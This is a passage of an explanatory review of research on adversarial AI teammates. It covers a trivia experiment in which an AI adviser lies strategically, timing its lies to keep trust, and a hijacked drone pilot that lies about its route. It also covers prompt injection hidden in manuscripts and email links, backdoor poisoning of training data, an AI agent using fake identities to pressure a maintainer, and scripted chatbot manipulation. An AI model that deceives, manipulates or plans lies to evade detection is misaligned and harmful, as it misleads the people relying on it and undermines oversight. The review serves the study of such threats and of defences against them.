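# Detecting an adversarial AI teammate: safeguards for human-AI teams and the evidence for them

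## What is an adversarial AI teammate, and how can a team come to have one?

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system who work on a shared task and influence each other's decisions. Today the AI member is often a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. It often advises the team by looking things up, comparing options and recommending one. An adversarial AI teammate is an AI member whose behaviour serves to harm the team or steer it towards an aim the team does not share. The system does not have to intend this. For example, an AI adviser counts as adversarial if a supplier has hijacked it to promote the supplier's products.

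Five kinds of safeguard might reveal an adversarial AI teammate. People can monitor how influence shifts within the team, compare the AI's advice with answers they reached without it, or have a second AI check the first. They can also require openness about the AI's part in the work, and warn and train the human members.

Most research on attacks against AI tests only whether an attacker can fool the model. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, sorted 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model, and found nine that engaged seriously with the people who use the model's output. The count is rough because the sorting relied largely on keyword and similarity filters. Experiments that do involve people mostly pair one person with one AI. In a rare exception, *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) placed a strategically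 lying AI adviser among three people playing a trivia game.

### What counts as a teammate

Researchers have not agreed on what makes an AI tool a teammate. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers into five types of team and found that one label covered very different arrangements. In one study, a person and an AI use facial recognition to control entry to a building; in another, two people and an AI carry out aerial reconnaissance. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings apply easily across such settings, so a result from a quiz game may not hold in a hospital.

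The definitions they quote also require a common goal, and they ask what it could mean to share a goal with an AI. If a teammate must share the team's goal, then "adversarial AI teammate" is a contradiction in terms, so the looser wording above requires members to share a task but allows that their aims may diverge. In the taxonomy that Hughes and Habli apply, an adviser has no authority over the people it advises, so an adversarial AI adviser does harm through decisions that people make.

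### One wrong recommendation, four explanations

Suppose a pharmacist, a nurse and a finance officer must choose a supplier of infusion pumps for their hospital. An AI adviser reads the bids, answers questions in the group's chat and recommends Supplier B. The recommendation is wrong because Supplier B's pumps have a record of failed alarms, and the adviser had access to that record.

The adviser may be faulty, in which case it misread a table and will misread another next week to somebody else's disadvantage. It may be biased toward well-known brands because its training text was full of them, and it would then favor them for any hospital. It may also have made an honest but mistaken case for Supplier B so persuasively that nobody checked it. The adviser is adversarial if someone with a stake in Supplier B is steering it.

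Persuasiveness alone doesn't make an adviser adversarial, though a hostile adviser can be persuasive too. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, use concealment to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Persuasion can work through reasons a person can consciously weigh, whereas manipulation often hides the influencer's purpose or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to bypass that conscious judgment. An adviser that argues hard for Supplier B on grounds the three can inspect is doing its job.

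A single wrong answer cannot show which of these cases a team faces, because all of them produce wrong answers. In the trivia experiment, Musaffar and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 75 per cent in the rounds when it behaved honestly, so an honest adviser was wrong about one time in four. A run of good answers does not show that an adviser is honest, either. People's trust follows the AI's performance, as Fan and colleagues observe in their literature review, and people often hesitate to use an AI again after a few conspicuous errors. An attacker who wants lasting influence therefore has reason to be right most of the time and to save the errors for decisions that matter.

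The pattern of errors over many decisions might distinguish the cases: whom the errors favour, when they occur, and whether they change once the team grows wary. Even then, an adviser with a fixed preference for Supplier B planted by a vendor may behave identically to one that picked up the same preference by accident. The origin of the preference hardly matters for the patients on the pumps, but it matters more for the remedy, because a team can learn to discount a fixed preference, while an opponent who can adjust the adviser's behaviour can respond to the discount.

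### How a team comes to have one

The best-documented way for an AI teammate to become adversarial is through the material it reads. An LLM receives both its user's request and the document it is working on as text, and it does not reliably distinguish commands from content. Someone can therefore give it instructions by putting them in the document, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 publicly posted academic manuscripts, found in July 2025, that contained instructions to AI reviewers in white or microscopic type, most of them demanding a positive review. In Lin's own trial, such instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism, but Lin also cites research in which manipulated text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

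Businesses have tried the same thing on AI assistants with a memory. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant a lasting preference. They came from 31 companies, including a supplier of security software. Typically the link sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button, and clicking it sent the user's assistant a request for a summary together with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In the pump case, one click by the finance officer weeks earlier could be enough, if the team shares that assistant. However, Microsoft documented only attempts, and their effect varied by assistant and over time. Several behaviours that others had reported no longer occurred when tested, and the post's story of a finance chief who commits millions on poisoned advice is hypothetical.

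Tampering can also happen earlier, in the data a model learns from. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They mixed in documents designed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor.

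The main attack made the models write gibberish. In smaller tests, the trigger switched the output from English to German, or made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The tests didn't cover skewed recommendations, so we can only infer that a similar number of documents could make an adviser favour Supplier B whenever the word "pump" comes up.

Outside the laboratory, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) traced pro-Kremlin propaganda into Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers draw training text. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, counted 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 one year later. Their presence in the archive does not prove that any developer trained a model on them. In DFRLab's tests, an older Meta model completed a 2023 article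 by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A model that can recite an article will also not necessarily give slanted advice.

Someone who controls an AI assistant from the start can make it adversarial without tampering with it later. An outsider can offer the team a free assistant with hidden instructions, and an insider who sets up the team's own assistant can add a few lines to its instructions. Smith and colleagues did roughly this in an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from an LLM that was pursuing a harmful objective the researchers had hidden from them. The experiment shows how little the method requires, but it does not document anyone doing this to a working team.

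A team may also have an AI member without knowing it. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes groups of three that talked by text for ten minutes. In some groups, one or two members were AI agents with a supportive or contrarian persona, and the researchers did not tell participants that this was possible. People who mistake an AI for a human colleague have no reason to use safeguards meant for AI, though an undisclosed AI is not necessarily adversarial and a supportive one might well help.

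Finally, a model might have an aim that no attacker gave it. Smith and colleagues note that training can introduce incentives that lead a model to steer users without any malicious instruction. Training can also reward a model for agreeing with people, though agreeableness is closer to bias than to hostility. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, cite research in which LLMs carried out elaborate deception in pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals at odds with what people wanted from them. That research makes it credible that a teammate could become adversarial in this way, but neither paper's argument relies on a case in which an AI adviser misled its own team to pursue a goal that emerged in training.

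The routes differ in whether the adversary can adjust the steering during the work, and this matters for every safeguard. Someone who hides a sentence in a bid or a document in a training set must usually fix the steering in advance and cannot watch how the pharmacist reacts. An operator who controls the adviser during the work can watch and adjust, and so could a capable model with its own aim. A check that catches steering fixed in advance may fail against an adversary who adapts to the check.

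### Answers, reasons and social pressure

Once an AI adviser has joined a team, it can influence the team through its answers. The trivia AI harmed its team by choosing when to give wrong answers. It didn't need deceptive rhetoric, so a filter that searches for manipulative language would have found nothing.

An adversarial AI can also mislead a team through the reasons it gives. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) showed more than 200 people AI answers with explanations, some of which made a persuasive case for a wrong answer. Participants reported nearly the same trust in the misleading explanations as in the honest ones. The most effective misleading explanations resembled a good expert's, with authoritative evidence, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the field. Participants reported their trust individually, with no colleague to object, so the result may overstate the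 effect on three people who talk to each other. It may also understate the effect, if the AI adviser convinces the nurse and the nurse then convinces the others.

The adviser can also apply social pressure, for example by flattering one member, siding with another or repeating itself until the rest give in. Researchers have begun to study when this can happen. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) examines how an AI's prominence in the interface shapes group discussions, using an agent with a preference that the participants did not know about.

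Each safeguard watches some of these channels and misses others.

| Channel | What it might look like in the pump case | Safeguards that watch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | The adviser backs Supplier B whenever the three disagree | Monitoring of influence patterns; comparison with independent answers; a second AI that answers the same question |
| Reasons | It quotes a reliability figure that leaves out the alarm failures | A second AI that checks the claims; transparency about sources and incentives; training |
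| Social pressure | It praises the nurse's judgement and tells the finance officer that time is short | Disclosure that the member is an AI; warnings and training; a monitor that reads the chat |

With disclosure, the pharmacist knows that the adviser is an AI, but this doesn't help them judge which pump is safer. In an answer-first procedure, people record their own answers before they see the AI's. The team can then compare those answers with the AI's recommendation, but the procedure does not stop the flattery that follows.

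### The vocabulary of trust and detection

An influence weight is the share of one member's decision that rests on another member's answer. If the nurse relies mostly on the AI and a little on the pharmacist, the AI has a large weight in her decision and the pharmacist a small one. The team's influence matrix is a table of these weights, with a row for each person who assigns them and a column for each member who receives them. The trivia players filled in such a table every round by handing out points. In an ordinary meeting nobody records the weights, so a monitor would have to estimate them from what people say and choose.

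Trust is an attitude, while reliance is acting on the AI's advice. Overreliance is acting on that advice when it is wrong. The finance officer may distrust the adviser but still follow its advice because the deadline is today. A study that asks people how much they trust an AI therefore doesn't measure whether they would rely on it.

A monitor is a program or person that watches the team's interaction for signs of an adversarial member. The one that Musaffar and colleagues tested reads the chat, the members' choices and the influence they assign to each other. A monitor's sensitivity, which some papers call recall, is the share of adversarial cases it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of honest cases it flags. Either figure alone can mislead about how good a monitor is, because a monitor that flags every case has perfect sensitivity and one that flags none has no false positives.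 Accuracy also misleads when most cases are honest because, as Musaffar and colleagues point out, a detector that labels every case helpful then scores well without catching any adversaries.

How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of checked AI teammates that are adversarial. If that share is very small, most of even a good monitor's alarms will be false, because honest teammates far outnumber adversarial ones. Nobody has a sound figure for the base rate in working teams. Microsoft's 50 prompts are attempts to change assistants, with no count of how many assistants they changed, and Lin calls the 18 manuscripts a lower bound and not an estimate of how often the practice occurs.

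## How does such a teammate harm a team?

*Learning to Lie*, the trivia experiment, gives the most direct answer so far. Musaffar and colleagues presented it at a workshop in 2025, and a revised version appeared under a slightly different title at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The detailed figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

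### The game and its scoring

Seventy-five university students played in person, in 25 teams of three, for 25 rounds. At the start of each round, the players chose how hard the next question should be. Each player then answered alone and stated how confident they were. The AI's answer appeared after that. The players discussed it in a chat, and each divided a fixed number of influence points among the team's four members, including the AI. At the end of the round, they saw the correct answer and the score. Musaffar and colleagues told the players that they would have to form an opinion of the AI, but not that it would turn against them.

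If each player's points add up to 1, they form the team's influence matrix A for that round. It has three rows but four columns, because the AI receives points and gives none. The team's score is the sum of all the points that went to members with the correct answer:

Score = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is 1 if member j was right and 0 if not. The highest score is 3, which a team gets if every player puts all their points on members who were right. A team therefore does well by working out who knows the answer. One expert and two guessers can still score 3 if the guessers recognise the expert.

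The paper reproduces a chat log from a fourth round. Two players had answered Berkshire and one had answered Hertfordshire. The AI, which had been right in all three earlier rounds, answered Hertfordshire, and the group moved toward that answer. One of the players who had picked Berkshire explained the switch as "only because AI". The group was already letting the AI settle a disagreement while it was still in its honest phase.

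### One round, worked through

Suppose each of the three players gives 0.3 of their points to the first human, 0.2 to each of the other two humans, and 0.3 to the AI. If only the first human has the right answer, the score depends on what the AI does.

| The AI | Share of each player's points on a correct member | Team score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tells the truth | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 1.8 |
| is absent, and the players rescale the other weights to add up to 1 | 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43 | about 1.29 |
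| lies | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The team loses 0.9 points when the AI lies instead of telling the truth. About 0.51 of that is help that the team would also have lost without the AI. The other 0.39 is damage in a stricter sense, because it leaves the team worse off than it would have been with no AI at all.

The gap between truth and lie is always three times the weight each player gives the AI, so it shrinks from 0.9 to 0.3 when that weight falls from 0.3 to 0.1. An adversary that lies in every round soon loses its influence because the players stop giving it weight.

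The example holds the weights fixed, which understates the harm. Real players assign their points after seeing the AI's answer. If the AI agrees with the second human, and each player then moves 0.1 from the first human to the second, the score drops to 0.6. There is some evidence that people are more likely to keep a wrong answer when an AI agrees with it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied 24 trivia matches in which 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents, none of them designed to attack. The players failed to use correct AI suggestions in 3.7 per cent of opportunities overall, but the rate rose to 60.7 per cent when an AI suggestion agreed with their initial wrong answer.

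### How the AI chose its lies

The AI's honest phase lasted ten rounds, with an accuracy of 75 per cent. The AI gained trust in this phase through the study's design, not by the AI's own choice. From round 11, a planning program took over. It had the correct answer and each player's answer before the AI responded, and it chose whether the AI would tell the truth or lie.

The AI answered correctly when all three players were right and incorrectly when all three were wrong. The researchers imposed both rules to keep the computation small, but the first also makes sense as a tactic. A lone wrong answer against three people who agree is conspicuous and persuades few, while a correct one sacrifices little and improves the AI's record. The program compared its options only in rounds where some players were right and others wrong. When it lied, it sided with the player who had the best record so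 far, provided that player was wrong in the current round, so the rest of the team saw the AI agreeing with their best colleague.

The program used model-based reinforcement learning. It simulated the coming rounds with a model of how the players' trust would react to each possible answer, then chose the answer with the greatest predicted harm across those rounds. It needed to forecast trust because a lie does damage now but reduces the trust that the AI could use later. Musaffar and colleagues built two models to make this forecast.

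One came from psychology. It treats a player's trust in a teammate as a random quantity whose average depends on the teammate's record:

average trust = (1 + wₛnₛ) ÷ (2 + wₛnₛ + w_f n_f)

The n's count the successes and failures that the player has seen, and the w's set how strongly the player reacts to each. With both w's set to 1, an AI that was right in eight of its first ten rounds has a trust score of 9/12, or 0.75. Three lies in a row lower it to 9/15, or 0.60. An AI that told the same three lies at the start would have a score of 1/5, or 0.20, so lies reduce trust less when they follow a good record. The researchers let the w's differ between humans and the AI and rescaled each player's trust to add up to 1.

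The other model was a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. It predicted the whole influence matrix from the round number, who was right in the current round and everybody's average over the last five. On teams the researchers had held back from its training, it predicted the players' weights best. The psychological model did worse at this than assuming everyone gets equal weight, though it was slightly better at tracking a team's total score. The later ICLR abstract by Musaffar and colleagues seems to judge the psychological model less harshly, saying it "does not lag too far behind".

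### What happened to the scores and to trust

Thirteen teams faced the attack that used the learned model, and twelve faced the one that used the psychological model. Both groups scored lower in the last 15 rounds than the researchers had projected from the first ten. The fall was statistically significant for the learned model (p below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a fall this large less than once in a hundred times) but not for the psychological model (p = 0.12). The psychological attack may have failed, or the experiment, with only twelve teams facing that attack, may have been too small to show a modest effect. An unsigned online summary of the ICLR version by Musaffar and colleagues gives falls of 24 per cent for the learned model and 15 per cent for the psychological one, but these figures are second-hand and best taken as approximate. Language models that replayed the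 same games also lost points to the attacks.

The two attacks also differed significantly from each other (p below 0.05). A better model of the team may make a better attacker, but the result may also reflect differences in the attacks' objectives and planning. The program with the learned model was designed to minimise the team's score. The program with the psychological model was designed to maximise the gap between the team's scores with and without the AI, and its objective included a further term for the AI's record of right and wrong answers. It planned to the end of the game, while the learned-model program planned five rounds ahead. Because the experiment measured the team's score, the learned-model program was directly targeting the measured outcome.

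Trust in the AI fell. Under the learned attack, the players put steadily fewer points on whatever answer the AI had chosen (p below 0.001 for the downward trend). Under the psychological attack, the decline was weak. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust the AI, but only after it has already done significant harm. I would not rely on the exact timing, because the measure is rough. It counts points on the AI's answer, so when the AI agreed with the best player, that player's points were included too.

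The players learned to discount the AI, but they barely revised their opinions of each other and did not learn to trust their best player or distrust their worst. Musaffar and colleagues offer two explanations and do not decide between them. The players' abilities may have been too similar to tell apart. Or the AI may have damaged the best player's reputation along with its own by agreeing with that player whenever they were wrong. If the second explanation is right, a team that removes the AI will still misjudge who knows what.

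The players also gave the AI fewer points on easy questions than on hard ones. The researchers suspect that a mistake on an easy question makes people lose a lot of trust in the AI at once. A careful adversary would therefore lie only on hard questions, where people rely on it most and are least able to tell a lie from an honest mistake.

### How much of the loss was the attack?

Every team had a helpful AI for the first ten rounds and a hostile one for the last fifteen. No team kept the helpful AI to the end or played the last fifteen rounds without an AI, so the fall in the score mixes the two losses from the worked round, the loss of a good adviser and the harm done by a bad one.

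Some rival explanations look weak. Hard questions made up 47 per cent of the first ten rounds and 49 per cent of the last fifteen, so the later material was not much harder. The players did not get worse either. The paper's table of accuracies, which appear to be the players' own, works out at about 42 per cent correct before the switch and 45 per cent after it, whereas fatigue would have lowered their accuracy. The table covers 375 rounds, which is 15 full games rather than 25.

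In the same table, the honest AI scored 75 per cent and the players 42, so a team would do worse simply by losing its advice. Suppose that the players always give the AI 0.3 of their points and spread the rest without regard to who is right. They would average about 1.56 points a round with the honest AI and about 1.26 without any AI, a fall of 19 per cent. The estimate is crude, because real players choose their weights more carefully. But it lies between the falls of 15 and 24 per cent in the unsigned summary, so much of the measured damage, and under the psychological attack perhaps all of it, could be the absence of good advice.

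When all three players are wrong, a team scores zero whether it has no AI or an AI that adds a fourth wrong answer. In these rounds, the adversary harms the team only by withholding the correct answer. If the players' errors were independent, all three would be wrong in about a fifth of rounds (0.58³ ≈ 0.20). The true share is probably higher, because players tend to find the same questions hard.

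A team still loses out when an AI teammate withholds help. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, humans and AI together did better than either did alone. A hospital that depends on an AI adviser for its purchasing suffers when the adviser stops being useful, whatever the reason. But a hospital deciding whether to have an AI adviser at all needs to know how a team with an adversarial AI compares with a team with no AI, which the experiment doesn't show.

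The experiment also lacked a control group whose AI made as many errors as the attacker but made them at random. Without one, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the attack's strategy from the effect of the AI's lower accuracy. Comparing four groups in the last fifteen rounds (honest AI, no AI, randomly wrong AI, adversarial AI) would settle most of this, but it would require recruiting many more teams.

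### What changes outside a quiz

The trivia players learned the right answer within minutes. The pharmacist, nurse and finance officer from the pump case may wait years to find out whether Supplier B's alarms fail, and will never find out how Supplier A's pumps would have performed on the same wards.

Real work seldom provides immediate feedback on who was right, which both helps and hinders the attacker. Players lost trust in the trivia AI because they kept seeing it fail. Without that feedback, the AI could lie and lose little trust, so Musaffar and colleagues think the harm could be greater in such settings. But their attacker's planning program also relied on a record of who had been right in each round, and in their ethics statement they call the attack largely ineffective in real-world scenarios. Both points are plausible. The program would not transfer to a hospital, but even without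 it an AI could be useful for months and then lie once about something that nobody can check.

The scoring also differs from real work. Trivia teams could hedge by spreading their points, so a lie might lose them only some of the points. The hospital has to buy one pump, so a lie can reverse its decision. Suppose the weights are the same as in the worked round and the two mistaken humans favour different suppliers. Without the AI, the right supplier has 43 per cent of the team's total weight and each wrong one has 29, so the right one wins. If the AI backs one of the wrong suppliers, that supplier wins with 50 per cent to the right one's 30. If the humans all back the right supplier, an AI with a weight of 0.3 doesn't change the purchase.

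### When an attack pays

The trivia experiment tested one kind of team and one level of AI accuracy. To see how the danger might vary with the people and the AI involved, Fan and colleagues, in *Position*, built a mathematical model and ran simulations of it. Their model has one person who makes a series of decisions with one AI. The person carries a reliance score, which changes after every task:

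new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × the AI's latest performance

The weight α sets how much the past counts. The person accepts the AI's answer if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise decides alone. The attacker chooses which tasks to corrupt, and its success is measured by the average error over all tasks, including those it leaves alone.

Suppose a person and an AI work through ten tasks, and the AI is attacked on one of them. The person errs 10 per cent of the time, the honest AI 20 per cent, and the corrupted AI always. If the attack comes on the first task, the person stops relying on the AI and decides the other nine alone, for an average error of (1 + 9 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.19. If it comes on the last, the person has relied on the AI throughout, and the average error is (1 + 9 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.28. The corrupted answer adds the same error in both cases, so the difference comes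 entirely from whether the person relied on the AI for the other nine tasks.

The harm from two attacks depends on their spacing. Two in a row at the start still give an average error of 0.19, because the person has stopped listening by the second. Two in a row at the end give 0.27. The attacker does the most harm by attacking on the first and last tasks and behaving well in between, so that the person's reliance recovers. If the recovery takes three tasks, the average error is 0.33. In the simulations, which also used ten tasks, two attacks did the most harm, and beyond two or three the harm levelled off or declined.

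These numbers rest on the assumption that the person is more accurate than the AI. In the trivia game the AI was more accurate, and putting the players' error rate of 58 per cent and the honest AI's 25 per cent into the same formulas reverses the advice. A single early attack that permanently scares people away from the AI then yields an average error of 0.62, while a single late one yields only 0.33. For a team that is weaker than its AI, losing confidence in the AI can do more harm than the lie that caused it, and some attackers aim to cause that loss of confidence.

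Fan and colleagues then varied the accuracy of the person and of the AI, mostly between 20 and 80 per cent. A more accurate AI lowered the attacker's success because it made fewer mistakes when it was answering honestly. The person's accuracy mattered more, and an expert could make up for a mediocre AI. The results were worst when both were poor. For the pump team, this suggests that a pharmacist who knows infusion pumps protects the hospital better than a more accurate adviser would. Attacks were also more successful when the person had a low reliance threshold, meaning that they readily accepted the AI's answers. A deadline makes the team more vulnerable, because people under time pressure tend to follow the AI, according to research that Fan and colleagues review.

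No human took part in the simulations, so they show what follows from the assumptions, not how people behave. Some assumptions favour the attacker, who knows exactly how the person's reliance works. Another favours the person, whose own judgement the attacker can never corrupt. The treatment of memory is also inconsistent, because the argument about timing assumes that recent experience dominates, while the simulations set α to 0.8, which gives most of the weight to the past. The finding that two attacks are best should therefore not be taken as a fact about people. The broader pattern, in which frequent errors reduce the attacker's influence and good behaviour restores it, fits the trivia players' decline in trust under attack.

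The model also leaves out other team members. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that people in a group may strengthen or weaken each other's reliance on the AI, and that a false claim can spread because a majority already believes it. Other research does little to fill this gap. They found nine papers on adversarial examples that dealt seriously with people: four on trust in AI, three on ethical and social implications, and two on human perception. None fell into their category for the impact on decisions.

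## Do people notice on their own, and do warnings or training help?

In an experiment at Arizona State University, teams of three flew a simulated drone to photograph ground targets. Each team had two volunteers and a "synthetic" pilot. On the last mission, the pilot headed for enemy territory and denied doing so. Only 41 per cent of the 22 teams stopped it. These teams had one chance to catch the pilot while it was misbehaving, unlike the trivia players, who came to distrust their AI after it had already harmed them.

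### The hijacked pilot

McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), paired up 44 people from a university community. In each pair, one person planned the route as navigator and the other was the photographer. A trained experimenter in another room played the pilot, using a restricted vocabulary so that the messages read like a program's, and the volunteers believed the pilot was software. Everyone communicated by text. Each team had ten missions of up to 40 minutes, split across two sessions one or two weeks apart.

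The researchers disrupted the missions in three ways. Sometimes a display showed wrong information or left information out, and sometimes the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed. The third was an attack in the last ten minutes of the tenth mission, when the pilot flew toward a forbidden waypoint and claimed to be going somewhere else. A team overcame the attack if either person reported it by chat to "intelligence", a role played by the experimenter, so that the mission could end.

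The success rate was 65 per cent for display failures, 64 per cent for the pilot's own failures and 41 per cent (nine of 22 teams) for the attack. The low rate for the attack is surprising because the experimenters had pointed out the waypoint during training, told the navigators to avoid it and explained whom to alert if the drone moved toward it. In the pump case, nobody has told the pharmacist that a recommendation of Supplier B is the danger sign.

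The teams' success rate against the attack can be compared only roughly with their rates for the other failures. Each team faced one attack, and nine successes in 22 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23 to 61 per cent. The other failures recurred across the missions, so the teams could practise on them. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) left the attack out of its analysis of the same experiment because it happened only once. The tenth mission was also the only one with a high workload, according to a companion paper, *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019). In these simulations, a high workload meant 20 targets instead of 11 to 13, so some teams may have missed the attack because they were busy.

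The companion paper also reports 20 teams. McNeese and colleagues excluded two of their 22 teams from one analysis, which might explain the difference, but that is a guess.

The score also does not distinguish noticing the attack from acting on it. A navigator who saw the drone turn, questioned the pilot and accepted the denial would count as a failure, as would one who saw nothing, so more than 41 per cent of the teams may have noticed something. The score recorded only whether a team overcame the attack, so it gives a sensitivity but no false positive rate.

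The volunteers were not especially trusting, but general wariness isn't enough to identify which message is a lie. Their average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 out of 5 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. (The paper gives two opposite descriptions of the scale, but the results make sense only if 5 means strong agreement.) The second questionnaire came after the attack, which may explain part of the fall. The volunteers also wanted a way to monitor the pilot (4.18) more than a way to monitor each other (3.30).

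McNeese and colleagues grouped the teams by performance, including how many failures they overcame. The low-performing teams tended to trust the pilot less, and their human members also trusted each other less. The researchers leave open whether low trust caused the poor performance or resulted from it.

### What separated the teams that caught it

*The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018) examines this question most closely, but it compares only two teams from the drone simulation, one high-performing and one low-performing. The high-performing team communicated more effectively during all three kinds of disruption and had more flexible communication patterns.

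The companion paper describes a similar pair of teams in more detail. In the better team, every member sent more messages during each disruption, and the team overcame every disruption, including the attack. The weaker team's members talked more when a display failed, and they solved that problem. When the pilot itself malfunctioned, the navigator took no part in the exchange. During the attack, the photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed or did not know anything was happening.

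The evidence on flexibility is less reliable. The researchers measured how often a team's pattern of messages repeated itself, from 0 per cent (never) to 100 per cent (perfectly). The better team scored 48 per cent and the weaker team 54 per cent, which makes the better team slightly less rigid. However, the companion paper describes the better team as more rigid. A six-point gap between two teams would mean little in any case.

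*Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) compared more teams in what appears to be the same experiment. High-performing teams sent more messages with new content, or between new combinations of sender and recipient, than middle-performing teams. This result concerns performance in general, not the attack. It is consistent with the idea that good teams try new ways of communicating when something looks wrong, but teams that are doing well may also have more time to write.

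Practice alone did not teach people to handle a misbehaving pilot. According to the companion paper, teams overcame more display failures as the missions went on, but fewer of the pilot's own failures. Demir and colleagues also found that teams adapted better to display failures, although overall success rates were nearly equal. They suggest that a broken display is more obvious, that odd behaviour by an agent takes longer to identify, and that people may let the agent's failure continue because they trust the agent too much and themselves too little.

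All three reasons could apply to the attack, which added a denial. A navigator unsure whether they misread the map gets an answer that seems to settle the question. The same could happen to the nurse in the pump case who asks the adviser about alarm failures and is told that none are on record. In both cases, the remedy is to check with a source other than the suspected team member.

A person also resisted an AI's pressure outside the laboratory. In August 2026, an AI agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer, who decides which code enters a freely shared program, to accept code. The maintainer refused, but could have done so without seeing through the identities, because maintainers can reject code on its merits. Whether people can tell that they are dealing with an AI is a separate question. Maintainers also routinely judge work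 from strangers, whereas the pump team invited its adviser in and has reason to want its help.

### Training people to expect less of the AI

The same research group later tested whether training makes drone teams more resilient. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) studied 30 teams, each again made up of two volunteers and an experimenter posing as a synthetic pilot. The teams received one of two special kinds of training or a control version, then faced display failures and pilot failures. The study included no hijacking, so its results bear on adversarial teammates only indirectly.

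One kind of training was meant to improve coordination by example. During a single training mission, the pilot offered and asked for information earlier than it normally would. The researchers hoped the volunteers would pick up the habit and keep it. Afterwards, these teams shared more information before anyone requested it, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. The researchers had expected the training to help mainly with display failures.

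The other kind of training taught the volunteers about the agent's limits. In the training mission, the agent behaved in ways designed to lower their expectations, and the training encouraged them to keep working with it when it went wrong. The aim was realistic trust, so that people would recognise a failure without giving up on the agent. Their trust held up better over time, but they performed no better than the control group.

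Stable trust is useful when the agent makes honest mistakes, but it could be a weakness when the agent has been hijacked. A team that has learned to expect mistakes can easily take a strange turn for another one, and a team that has learned to persist may keep correcting the pilot. Repeating instructions can help when a pilot has misinterpreted them. A hijacked pilot has already interpreted them correctly, so the useful response is to report it to someone who can stop the mission. No team in the later experiment had to choose between correcting a hijacked pilot and reporting it, so this danger is an inference from how the training works.

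In the hijacking experiment, by contrast, the navigators did receive training aimed at the attack, which named a place and a response. But because every team was trained, we can't tell whether the training greatly raised the success rate or made no difference. Adding a group of untrained navigators would be simple, and we would learn more from it about defending a team than from another study of ordinary failures.

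Training against a specific attack helps only if somebody can predict what the attack will look like. Staff at an airfield may know which places a drone must never visit, but the pump team could not learn in advance which supplier the adviser has been paid to favour. The team might still be able to learn a rule such as "check every reliability figure against the regulator's records", which would cover many attacks.

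### Warnings given in advance

A general warning teaches people the tactics a manipulator might use before they meet any of them. Psychologists call this prebunking, and most of the evidence for it comes from research on misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which prebunking helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five other studies it cites, with 7,286 people, training made people better at spotting emotional manipulation, but it improved their ability to tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

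Those experiments mainly used fixed material such as posts and articles. A conversation with an AI is harder to judge, because manipulative replies are mixed in with useful ones and the person has to keep making decisions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore tested warnings given before live conversations and alerts shown during them. They preregistered their predictions and main measures. Each participant worked alone with one AI, so the experiment did not test teams.

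The researchers recruited 150 adults in the United States and assigned 30 to each of five conditions. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies contained scripted manipulation, two of each of five types: flattery, favouritism toward a brand, claims to human memories or feelings, slipping in a topic the user hadn't asked about, and encouraging something harmful. In one case the chatbot warmly described a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, which it dismissed in one plain sentence.

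People could flag any message they thought was manipulative, which measured whether they recognised manipulation. They also made a choice after each manipulative reply, such as which hotel to book or whether to accept a suggestion, and these choices measured whether they resisted the manipulation.

| Condition | Manipulative replies that people flagged | Steered choices in which people followed the AI |
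| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live alert that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
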